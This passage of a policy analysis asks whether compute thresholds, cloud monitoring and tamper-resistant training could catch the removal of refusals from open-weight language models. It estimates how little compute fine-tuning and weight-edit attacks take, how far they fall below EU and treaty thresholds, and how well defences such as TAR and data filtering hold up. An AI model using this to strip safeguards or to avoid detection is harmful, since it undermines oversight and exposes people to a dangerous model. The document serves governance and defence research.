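The first two threshold columns give the EU's fallback thresholds for modified models, the lower of which applies only if the original model has no systemic risk. The last two columns give thresholds for new models. They are included for scale and would not normally apply to someone who removes refusals.

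The last row comes from Chen and colleagues, whose list of the compute used for their own version of Qwen includes a trial of a weight edit without training, of the kind people use to suppress refusals. The row shows the compute used for one attempt on a very large model, and a successful removal may need a very different amount.

The trial occupied 16 Nvidia B200 processors for 80 minutes. Chen and colleagues estimated its compute at 5.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by assuming 30% utilisation, but the real number is probably much smaller. At two operations for each of the 17 billion parameters that a token passes through, 5.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to process 1.5 billion tokens, about 1,700 times as many as in Volkov's job. Unless the trial included an enormous amount of searching and testing, the processors must have spent most of the time holding the model in memory.

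### How wrong could these figures be?

The ceilings assume 100% utilisation, so any lower figure would widen the gaps. An amateur who achieved 10% utilisation would have used a tenth of the operations in the table for the same rental time.

Low-precision arithmetic could narrow these gaps, because processors run it faster and the European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. NVIDIA's technical overview lists a top speed of 2,496 trillion operations per second for the A100, on 4-bit whole numbers and with a feature that skips some of the zeros. That is eight times the speed used above. Volkov stored the frozen weights at low precision, but the arithmetic may have run at higher precision, so a factor of eight is very likely far too high. Applying it anyway raises the ceiling for the 70-billion-parameter model to 6.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is still about 5,000 times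 below a third of 10²³.

Failed attempts are harder to bound because studies rarely report them. If Volkov had run the 45-minute job a thousand times before it worked, he would have used 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/40 of the lowest threshold. Allowing for the eightfold error as well would raise the total to about a fifth of the lowest threshold and 1/1,500 of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The allowance of 100 A100-hours is closer to the threshold. About 300 attempts of that length would reach a third of 10²³ FLOP if the processors ran at peak speed. They would cost $45,000 at the $1.50 an hour that Gade and colleagues paid, so a determined but very inefficient group could in principle reach that total. However, the European Commission would probably not count most of that compute, because its guidelines exclude work that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research.

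Having another model write the training examples adds little compute relative to the thresholds. Even a model that used a trillion parameters for every token would need about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to produce 900,000 tokens, about twice the ceiling for Volkov's larger job. Discarding nine out of ten examples would raise that to 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

All the removals counted online would together also fall below the limit of a third of 10²³ FLOP. The 2026 count of altered models described earlier included 3,471 classed as originals. If each had taken as much compute as the ceiling for Llama 3 70B, the total would be 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, about one eleventh of that limit.

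### The one-third test on Llama 3

The European Commission's indicative test is whether a modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The fallback applies only when the modifier can't work out that figure, which is easy to estimate for Llama 3.

Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the 70-billion-parameter model took

6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

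A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 2.5 million times the ceiling for Volkov's job. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a third of the original compute is about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, also 2.5 million times the ceiling for that model's job.

The two ratios match because the number of parameters cancels out. Call the parameters N, the tokens in the removal d and the tokens in the original training D. With four operations per parameter per token for LoRA and six for the original training, the removal's share of the original compute is

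(4 × N × d) ÷ (6 × N × D) = 2d ÷ 3D

With 900,000 tokens for d and 15 trillion for D, the share is 4 × 10⁻⁸, or four millionths of one percent. The test asks for a third, about eight million times more. (This is larger than 2.5 million because it assumes 30% utilisation instead of 100%.)

Crossing the threshold therefore takes the same proportion of a model's training text at any size, but more compute for a larger model. Adding 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $2.8 million at the earlier prices, would be enough for the 8-billion-parameter Llama but not for the 70-billion-parameter one. Developers tend to train newer models on more text, which raises D, while Dombrowski and colleagues used the same 51 examples at every size. If d stays the same as D grows, refusal removal will take an even smaller share of the original compute.

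### Modifications that do come near

Thomson Reuters changed Qwen3.5-397B far more than removing its refusals would. Chen and colleagues calculated the compute using the EU's hardware method, so their figures can be compared directly with the thresholds.

The total came to 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. More than half of that, 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, went to continued pre-training, which repeats the first stage of training with new text. This stage ran on 128 B200s for nearly 12 days. Two rounds of reinforcement learning took another 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP, including the compute from 32 processors used only to score answers. Some smaller stages made up the rest.

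That total may be too high because it assumes 85% utilisation during continued pre-training, and Epoch AI considers anything above 75% very unlikely even on a single processor. At 30% utilisation throughout, the total would be about 2.1 × 10²³. The original total is about 14 times the fallback of a third of 10²³, and the lower one is about 6 times the fallback.

Thomson's compute exceeds a third of the original model's only if Alibaba trained the original with less than 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a published figure is hard to find. With 17 billion parameters in use per token, that limit corresponds to about 14 trillion training tokens. Two of the small models in the European Commission's worked examples were trained on 36 trillion. If Qwen3.5 was too, its training took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Thomson added only an eighth of that. Without Alibaba's figure, a project with a final run costing up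 to $450,000 could fall on either side of the one-third test.

The smaller Thomson model, built on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, took 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about five times the fallback threshold. It would also exceed the one-third threshold if training the original Qwen model took less than 4.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Chen and colleagues point out that both models are well below 10²⁵ FLOP and conclude that neither falls under the EU's systemic-risk rules. They count only the compute they added, but the guidelines require including the original model's training compute. With that included, the larger model would still total about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP if Qwen3.5 was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

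Cursor, which makes a programming tool, modified Kimi K2.5 more heavily. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pre-training on mostly code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), a Cursor employee said that roughly a quarter of the pre-training came from the base model. If the same share holds for total compute, Cursor added about three times the compute Moonshot had used, or about nine times the EU's one-third threshold.

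Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of the next version's compute to additional training, which would be 5.7 times the original model's compute and 17 times the one-third threshold. These are a company's claims about its own product, and Cursor had a reason to stress its own contribution because it had been criticised for not disclosing the Kimi base. But the added compute could be much lower than claimed and still exceed the threshold. In reinforcement learning the model generates a great many attempts, and a regulator might decide that generating them does not directly contribute to updating the weights. Even if nine tenths of the added compute were excluded for that reason, the rest would be 57% of the original.

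Training Composer 2.5 may even have taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters per token, so training it on 15 trillion tokens, as many as Llama 3, would have taken 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that was 15% of Composer 2.5's total compute, the total was 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Adding an ability and exposing one

Before training Thomson for legal and tax work, Chen and colleagues made a version of Qwen that followed a different set of values. That work, including the trial edit, took 5.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/900 of the compute used in the later training. The table shows average test scores, in percent, at each stage.

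| Model | Compute added | Political neutrality | Legal work | Tax work | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.5-397B | – | 51.5 | 73.3 | 81.9 | 73.5 |
| After the change of values | 5.1 × 10²⁰ | 85.3 | 72.7 | 79.3 | 75.3 |
| Thomson | a further 4.6 × 10²³ | 97.3 | 78.4 | 85.1 | 76.7 |

The low-compute stage changed the political neutrality score by 34 points and the ability averages by no more than three. The small rise in general ability came entirely from a test on long documents. The high-compute stage raised legal and tax scores by about six points each. The low-compute stage also lowered the model's score in adversarial safety testing from 95.9 to 78.8, and the later training raised it to 93.4.

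Changing the model's values lowered its score on a test of long legal assignments from 70.6 to 56.3, before the later training raised it to 85.7. Volkov's school maths results suggested that removing refusals can do similar harm to work with many steps. But the comparison supports the view that adding an ability can take a lot of compute, while changing whether or how a model uses an ability it already has takes little.

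Returns also diminish differently. Qi and colleagues got no more harmful answers from a hundred examples than from fifty, so someone removing refusals soon has no reason to continue. Cursor found that its model's error in predicting the company's own code kept falling in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training. Each further improvement of the same size took a multiple of the previous effort, but a company has a reason to keep spending because the model keeps improving.

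Some training that uses a lot of compute may not add ability. Several researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose solutions it could already find some of the time. This can be tested by giving the model several attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Training that only made the model more consistent would raise its average score but not the number of problems solved this way. Cursor reports that both rose, and infers that its model learned to solve problems it previously could not. The result suggests this but doesn't establish it, because a solution that the earlier model found once in ten thousand attempts would look new in a test that allowed far fewer.

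Refusal removal is a much clearer case of exposing an ability the model already has. Knowledge scores hardly changed in the FAR.AI tests, and rewording the prompt drew many harmful answers from an unmodified Llama 2.

Adding ability may not always take a lot of compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach leading capabilities while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and letting a model compute for longer when it answers. A modification that uses a third of the original compute has very probably changed the model in some important way, but low compute use is weak evidence that nothing important has changed.

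## Could a lower or differently counted threshold catch them?

A threshold would have to fall to about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to cover the removal that used the least compute among those Volkov timed. A gaming card can perform that many operations in seven minutes. Lawmakers could also change what a threshold counts. If they counted the original model's compute toward each altered version, the law could cover removals regardless of how little compute they used, but it would also cover every harmless version of the same model.

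### A fixed threshold near 10¹⁸ FLOP

The GeForce RTX 4090 is a graphics card for video games. It cost $1,599 when it went on sale in October 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Reveals Ada Lovelace GPU Secrets*. NVIDIA rates it at 165.2 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, it would reach 10¹⁸ FLOP in

10¹⁸ ÷ (1.652 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 15,100 seconds

or about 4.2 hours. At the card's full rating of 450 watts, that takes 1.9 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

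A great deal of ordinary work would exceed a threshold of 10¹⁸ FLOP, including training that a student could run overnight without knowing the threshold existed. By the six-operations formula, 10¹⁸ FLOP is enough to fine-tune all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model on 24 million tokens, or to train a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on 1.7 billion tokens. The Alpaca project's 24 GPU-hours come to about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on A100s at 30% utilisation, eight times the threshold.

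The same threshold would miss both removals that Volkov timed, since even the larger took at most 8.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A regulator who lowered the threshold enough to include the smaller removal would receive notices about nearly all language-model training and could not tell from the FLOP figures which notices mattered.

Adding a condition about the type of model would not help much. The EU's 10²³ threshold has such a condition, which excludes weather-forecasting models, but fine-tuned chatbots meet it whether or not their refusals have been removed.

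### A smaller share of the original compute

To cover Volkov's runs, the EU would have to lower its one-third threshold about eight million-fold, to one part in 25 million of the original training compute. An advantage of a relative threshold is that the same fraction fits both the 8-billion- and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which no single FLOP threshold can do.

Such a fraction in effect limits the amount of fine-tuning text. For Llama 3, one part in 25 million allows about 600,000 tokens of full fine-tuning, or roughly 450,000 words. LoRA takes fewer operations per token, so the same compute covers about 900,000 tokens. A company that fine-tunes a model on a few months of customer emails could easily use more.

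Regulators would also have to keep adjusting the fraction. One pass over Dombrowski and colleagues' 51 examples, at 500 tokens each, is about one part in 590 million of Llama 3's training. Developers also keep training on more text, so for a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, 2.4 times as many as Llama 3, the fraction would have to be 2.4 times smaller to catch Volkov's job.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) describes a different relative threshold, tied to the largest model trained so far. For the next three months, a regulator might require extra reports on any new model trained with at least a tenth of that model's compute. With the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would now be about 10²⁶. This would keep the threshold up to date without new legislation, which Hooker wants. But the threshold would rise with the frontier, while the compute needed to remove refusals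 stays the same or falls.

### Inheriting the original model's compute

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a cumulative count in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues for preventing the development of superhuman AI. He counts a fine-tuned model's compute as the original model's total plus the compute used for fine-tuning and preparing its data. In one example, he combines this count with a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP and a register of all training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 already adds up a model's compute in much the same way.

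Suppose a law covered every model whose total training compute, including the compute used to train the model it was derived from, exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. Training Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a copy with its refusals removed would be covered even if the removal took no compute. This is the only way of counting training compute that would cover a model whose weights were edited without further training.

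A cumulative rule would also cover every other model derived from a large one. A hospital's version that summarises patient records inherits the same 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and so does a copy compressed to fit a smaller machine. By the count in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, about one in sixty models on Hugging Face has been altered to remove refusals. That ratio is only a rough guide, because the site also hosts many models not derived from a large one, but the rule would probably cover dozens of ordinary models for each one that had lost its refusals.

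Small models fall outside the rule. A copy of Llama 3 8B starts with about 7 × 10²³ FLOP from the original model's training, and no realistic amount of fine-tuning to remove refusals would bring the total near 10²⁵ FLOP.

When a small model is distilled, meaning it learns from a larger model's output, Aguirre adds the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's total. On a strict reading, if someone removed Llama 3 8B's refusals with examples written by a very large model, that model's training compute might count too. But developers now use machine-written examples for all sorts of fine-tuning, and the same rule would raise those totals as well.

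A cumulative threshold could still be useful as the first half of a rule, to identify the model families capable enough to worry about. A second test could then check those models for missing refusals. However, it is this second test that would detect removals, and it would not count compute.

### Thresholds in dollars or examples

In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, says one reason for using FLOP thresholds is that training compute tracks the cost of training a model. If so, a threshold in dollars would be mostly equivalent to one in FLOP. On an H100 at 30% utilisation and $3 an hour, 10¹⁸ FLOP costs about $3, and Volkov's larger job cost less than $2.50.

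Lawmakers would also have to lower a dollar threshold regularly to keep covering the same jobs as computing gets cheaper. People who already own a suitable card pay only for electricity.

The figure would be higher if it included the resources used to produce the examples as well as the processor time. But the second person to remove a model's refusals can reuse the first person's examples, and someone who downloads a model with its refusals already removed doesn't need examples or processor time for the removal.

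A threshold counted in training examples would leave even less room to lower it, since Qi and colleagues used ten examples and Microsoft used one. Examples also vary in size, and one can be a single sentence or a long conversation. A threshold of one example would cover all fine-tuning but not the weight edits.

### When there is no training to count

A law could try to cover weight edits by defining training broadly. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), defines a training run unusually broadly, as any process that optimises an AI's parameters "using gradient-based or other search/learning methods". An edit calculated once from measurements is hard to describe as optimisation, but the phrase about search methods might well cover a program that tries many edits and keeps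 the best. Either way, the compute used would be tiny by the treaty's standards.

The law could instead count all the operations behind an edit, including those that only run the model. An 8-billion-parameter model takes 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to process a million tokens, whether someone is measuring its refusals or using it for everyday tasks. A threshold low enough to cover the measurements would therefore also cover ordinary use.

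Some researchers have a different reason for wanting to count the compute a model uses while answering. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model trained below a threshold may match one above it if it computes for longer on each answer, and describes this as a threat to the whole approach of training thresholds. It also expects serious problems with simply adding training compute and answering compute together. For refusal removal, the sum would at best identify altered models that had become popular. The 8-billion-parameter model would pass 10¹⁸ FLOP after about 62 million tokens of use, whether or not it had been altered.

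### Who would notice?

A threshold has an effect only if someone finds out that a developer has crossed it. Under the European and American laws, the developer usually reports its own training runs. A company planning to spend $100 million has a legal department and a reputation to protect, but someone who strips a model's refusals on purpose has little reason to file a report.

An investigator who later found the altered model could compare its weights with the original's and see that they differ, but could not tell how many operations the change took. Ten minutes of work could produce weights that look as different from the original's as ten hours would. Proving that somebody had crossed a threshold of 10¹⁸ FLOP would require records from the machine that made the change.

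Companies that rent out processors hold such records. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that these providers should act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments, much as banks do in preventing money laundering. Providers would record who used how much compute, verify customers' identities and activities, and cut off customers who broke the rules. They would also protect the models they host from theft.

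Much of this looks feasible. Providers already collect billing information and basic data on how their hardware is running. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell large-scale training from large-scale use of a finished model and to estimate the operations involved. But they say checking what a customer trains on is "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", although future "confidential computing" services might let customers prove facts about a job without revealing its contents.

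Training on harmful requests with compliant answers uses a processor in the same way as training on tax questions of the same length, so a provider would have to read the examples to tell them apart. A hosted fine-tuning service can do that because customers submit their examples to it, but OpenAI's checks in 2023 let through the examples from both the Qi and Zhan teams.

Heim and colleagues also limit their proposal to customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. They want to exempt individuals and small firms, partly to protect privacy. Volkov's larger job cost at least four million times less. Extending identity checks to everyone who rents one processor for 45 minutes would completely change the proposal.

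Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set out to make American providers identify their foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. Identity checks could also help with refusal removal without a threshold. If an altered model contributed to a crime, records of who had rented which processors might help the police trace whoever altered it. Heim and colleagues count this kind of investigation among the main purposes of record keeping.

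Later research has made it easier to recognise training without access to the model or the data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that uses only readings the processor already provides, such as its power draw, temperature and memory use. Across nine types of Nvidia processor, it distinguished training from other runs with 98.2% accuracy, before the researchers tried to disguise the training.

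In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 instead of relying on the processor's own readings. A classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish between training, use of a finished model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. It could recognise training mainly by the step in which the optimiser updates the weights. The machine's owner can't fake the probe's readings by changing what the software reports, but somebody has to attach the probe, and the regulator would probably need continuous monitoring on site.

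*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) works at the scale of a whole building and models fine-tuning separately from the dominant training run. None of these methods is designed to detect what a fine-tuning job teaches the model. A weight edit without training also lacks the optimiser step that identified training in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings.

### Home computers and inference chips

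Much of the hardware that can remove a model's refusals isn't covered by any such system. Rahman and Tajdari included gaming cards in their tests but note that governance proposals generally don't cover consumer hardware. When people use their own cards at home, there is no provider to keep a record.

Data centres also hold many processors that nobody buys for training large models. NVIDIA sells the L4 for video, graphics and running finished models. It draws 72 watts and performs 121 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, about an eighth of an H100's speed. A provider could monitor these processors, but a rule aimed at large training clusters gives it no reason to. The table shows how long each processor would take at 40% utilisation.

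| Compute | RTX 4090 | L4 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP (Volkov's 8B removal) | 7 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 4.2 hours | 5.7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 3.3 × 10²² FLOP (lowest EU fallback) | 16 years | 22 years | 2.7 years |

Memory limits the small cards more than speed does. The RTX 4090 and the L4 have 24 gigabytes each, so neither can hold a 70-billion-parameter model, even at half a byte per parameter. Anyone altering a model that large needs several cards or a rented machine. Cloud checks would therefore be more effective for the largest models, which are also the most dangerous without refusals.

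### How many false alarms would a good detector raise?

The following example assumes a hypothetical detector that distinguishes refusal removal from other fine-tuning. Its numbers are invented, except for the error rates, which come from Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. That classifier had the easier task of telling training from everything else. It recognised 98.90% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other runs.

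Say that a large cloud provider hosts a million fine-tuning jobs a year and that 1,000 of them remove a model's refusals. The detector would catch

1,000 × 0.989 = 989

and miss 11. Of the other 999,000 jobs, it would flag

999,000 × 0.0306 ≈ 30,570

by mistake. Only about 3% of its alarms would be right, with roughly 31 innocent customers under suspicion for every guilty one.

In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97% of the runs that the classifier flagged were training. The error rates are the same in both cases, but about half of the runs in their test were training, while only one job in a thousand here is a removal. When the target is that rare, most flags are false alarms unless the classifier almost never makes a mistake.

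| Removals per million jobs (invented) | Share of innocent jobs flagged | Removals caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.06% | 989 | 30,570 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 3.06% | 9,890 | 30,290 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 989 | 999 | 50% |

For nine out of ten of its flags to be correct in the first case, the detector could flag only about 0.011% of innocent jobs, roughly one in 9,000. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier produces a probability and the user chooses the cut-off, so the provider could set it to flag fewer innocent jobs, but it would then catch fewer of the real removals.

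Reviewing the 31,559 alarms in the first case might be manageable. At half an hour each, they would take about 15,800 hours, the work of eight or nine full-time employees for a year, which a large cloud company could afford. Privacy is a harder problem. To clear the innocent customers, reviewers would have to read some 30,000 sets of training data, many of which presumably contain medical, legal or commercial secrets.

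### What very low limits are for

The best case for lower thresholds comes from people trying to stop much more than refusal removal. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, based partly on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposed a "Compute Pause Button", with controls on data centres large enough to train models beyond a critical level.

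MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 proposes the strictest compute limits. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would also ban further training above 10²³ FLOP on models that already existed when it took effect. Any training below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

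Scher and colleagues want a low threshold to prevent superintelligence, which they define as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much compute building one would take, so they want a wide safety margin. They also expect better methods to cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, so a threshold that looks far too low today might not be low by the time governments agree on it. This reasoning is hard to fault if one accepts their view of the danger.

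Limits as low as these would catch many modifications that add ability. Even the lower estimate for Thomson Reuters' version of Qwen, about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, exceeds the limit for existing models, so the project would have been illegal without an exemption, as would Cursor's much larger additions to Kimi K2.5.

Refusal removal would still fall below the proposed threshold. Monitoring would begin at 10²² FLOP, and Volkov's larger job used at most about 1/12,000 of that. Scher and colleagues would also let people keep groups of chips equivalent to up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At the speed they assume, 16 H100s could perform that job's operations in under a minute. They chose these figures partly to leave hobbyists alone. An RTX 4090 at 40% utilisation would need nearly five years to reach 10²² FLOP. MIRI concedes that even clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably.

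One clause in the draft might have some effect on the largest models, because it limits memory as well as speed. A group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total counts as a cluster and must be in a monitored facility. The published weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1,560 gigabytes, so anyone who loaded the whole model at that size would have to do so where inspectors could watch. The inspectors would have no grounds to object, though, as long as the training stayed below 10²² FLOP.

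Scher and colleagues say that many capable models are already public and that governments can't feasibly stop people from using them, but they think preventing "large modifications" is feasible. They accept that if methods kept improving, home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and consider it morally undesirable to try. They propose restricting research into better methods instead, which keeps the thresholds well above home hardware. So even the people with the strongest reasons for low limits have rejected a threshold near 10¹⁸.

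Capping the training of new models at 10²⁴ FLOP could indirectly reduce the harm from refusal removal, because later open-weight models would be less capable than they would be without the cap. That benefit does not extend to models that people have already downloaded. By Scher and colleagues' count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the treaty would allow their continued use. They write that if one of those models could already cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would take more invasive measures.

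## Can developers make removal expensive enough to register?

A threshold could also cover refusal removal if removal took far more compute than it does now. Developers have two main ways to increase the compute needed. They can train a model so that its safeguards survive later fine-tuning, or they can leave hazardous material out of the training data, so that a model without refusals has less dangerous knowledge. The second method has done better in tests, but the attack that the model resisted used only about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The EU's lowest threshold for modified models, a third of 10²³ FLOP, is about 2,700 times higher.

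### Training against simulated attacks

Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives attempts to change the weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to train it into a model with a method they called TAR. They first gave the model an ordinary safeguard. Then they simulated an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps (a step is one update of the weights), measured how well the attack had worked, and adjusted the original weights so that it would work less well next time. They repeated this 750 times for hazardous knowledge. Since the easiest way to frustrate an attacker is to ruin the model, they also penalised damage to its ordinary abilities:

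total penalty = a × (success of the simulated attack) + b × (loss of ordinary ability)

For biology they set a to 4 and b to 1.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. The undefended model answered 70.5% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. Four other methods of suppressing knowledge lowered that score at first, but the attacks brought it back to between 61 and 66% on average. With TAR, the average after the attacks was 35.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. TAR also lowered the model's score on unrelated subjects from 67.3 to 54.7%.

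The results for refusals were much weaker. Five attacks raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded to an average of 72.5% on the ordinary model and 63.9% on the TAR version. The TAR version also scored lower for conversation, at 6.3 out of 10 compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model. The averages probably overstate the defence's strength, because an attacker needs only the most effective attack.

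Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined several such defences with attacks of up to 1,000 steps. They found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and that the defended model wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities. They cautioned against relying too much on the methods as they stood, but didn't dismiss the aim of increasing the resources an attacker needs.

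### What the 2026 benchmarks found

Defences had been hard to compare because each research team chose its own attacks and measure of success. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against the same nine attacks, with 40 settings for each pair of model and attack. It scored answers to harmful requests for compliance, detail and plausibility on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge.

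Every model scored at least 0.74 under its worst attack, and undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.90. The published TAR model scored 0.12 lower than the Llama model it was built on, but before any attack it answered only 18% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the Llama model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for some, but less than half, of that loss.

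Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, to three models each, and none withstood the full attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' knowledge scores to below 10%, yet the attacked models still had average harm scores of at least 0.70. Size alone offered no protection in smaller trials on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters, which had harm scores between 0.86 and 0.93.

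Some defences did help against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and with only 2% harmful examples in the training data. After the team tuned its settings, one defence lowered the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but it did almost nothing against the full-strength attack. A claim of resistance therefore means little unless the attack budget is reported with it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers put the state of the art at several hundred.

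Testing a model only before and after an attack also can't show when the safeguard failed, which is needed to calculate how much compute it took to remove. *TamperTest*, another new benchmark, tracks the model throughout the fine-tuning run and summarises its course in a single measure. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that defences against malicious fine-tuning weaken as training continues.

### Leaving the material out

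Fine-tuning can quickly restore an ability that a model has learned to hide, but if the model never learned the facts, an attacker has to teach them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on hazardous biology.

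The filter first checked each document for 6,178 technical terms. If a document contained two or more of them, a small language model classified whether it was actually about the hazardous subjects. The strictest version skipped the language model and excluded every document with two or more terms. The version that used the most compute took 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to build and run, or 0.83% of the compute for training the model.

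On biology questions that other models could not answer by looking at the options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the most strictly filtered one 35%. When the models had to rate each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives, they scored 36% and 24%, compared with 25% for guessing. Filtering barely changed general knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the biology that filtering had removed, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. They report substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times that of the best safeguards added after training, but say that better attacks than theirs very likely exist. They also found no convincing benefit from teaching the model false biology in addition to filtering.

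Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with active suppression. They filtered medical text, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, out of the training data but kept some of it for suppression. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step in the opposite direction on this text, which made the model worse at predicting it. Then they counted how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At about 1 billion parameters, filtering alone took 0.10 million tokens to undo and suppression took 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. At 113 million parameters, suppression took only 0.39 million tokens to undo, so the defence became stronger as the models grew.

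Filtering failed after 100,000 tokens in one study and held for 305 million in the other. The models and the filtered subjects differed, but the results probably diverged mainly because the studies used different tests. The first measured how well a model predicted the text of medical papers, which improves quickly as the model learns their vocabulary and style. The second measured how well a model answered expert questions, which requires particular facts. The second test is clearly better for estimating danger, so a defence that looks weak on the first may still be worth having.

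*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports a "7000× compute slowdown" in medicine for a model of 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford removed individual medical words and passages from the training data instead of whole documents, and the filtered model ended up about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with a 7,000th of the compute. The figure compares two ways of training from scratch, so it does not mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much fine-tuning. When Glarou and Jaggi tested this kind of filter, 0.23 million tokens were enough to undo it, about twice as many as for document filtering. An attacker can train on concentrated medical text, whereas the filtered model had learned from the traces that filtering left behind.

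### How many tokens would reach the threshold?

By the six-operations formula, the attack in *Deep Ignorance* took

6 × 6.86 × 10⁹ × 3.05 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The hardware method gives an upper limit of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP for 17 hours on two H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s. A third of 10²³ FLOP is about 280 times that limit.

The table compares this with the other two defences. The TAR figure is probably too high, because it assumes 500 tokens per example and combines the longest run with the largest number of examples per step. The last row gives the point at which fine-tuning had undone the defence, while the other two rows give the size of the attack.

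| Defence | Model | Fine-tuning | FLOP | Times below a third of 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR (Tamirisa and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 500 steps, at most 64,000 examples | about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 22,000 |
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion parameters | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2,700 |
| Filtering with suppression (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1.03 billion parameters | 2.09 million tokens | about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 2.6 million |

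To push an attacker over the line, a defence on the 6.9-billion-parameter model would have to withstand

(3.3 × 10²²) ÷ (6 × 6.86 × 10⁹) ≈ 8.1 × 10¹¹ tokens

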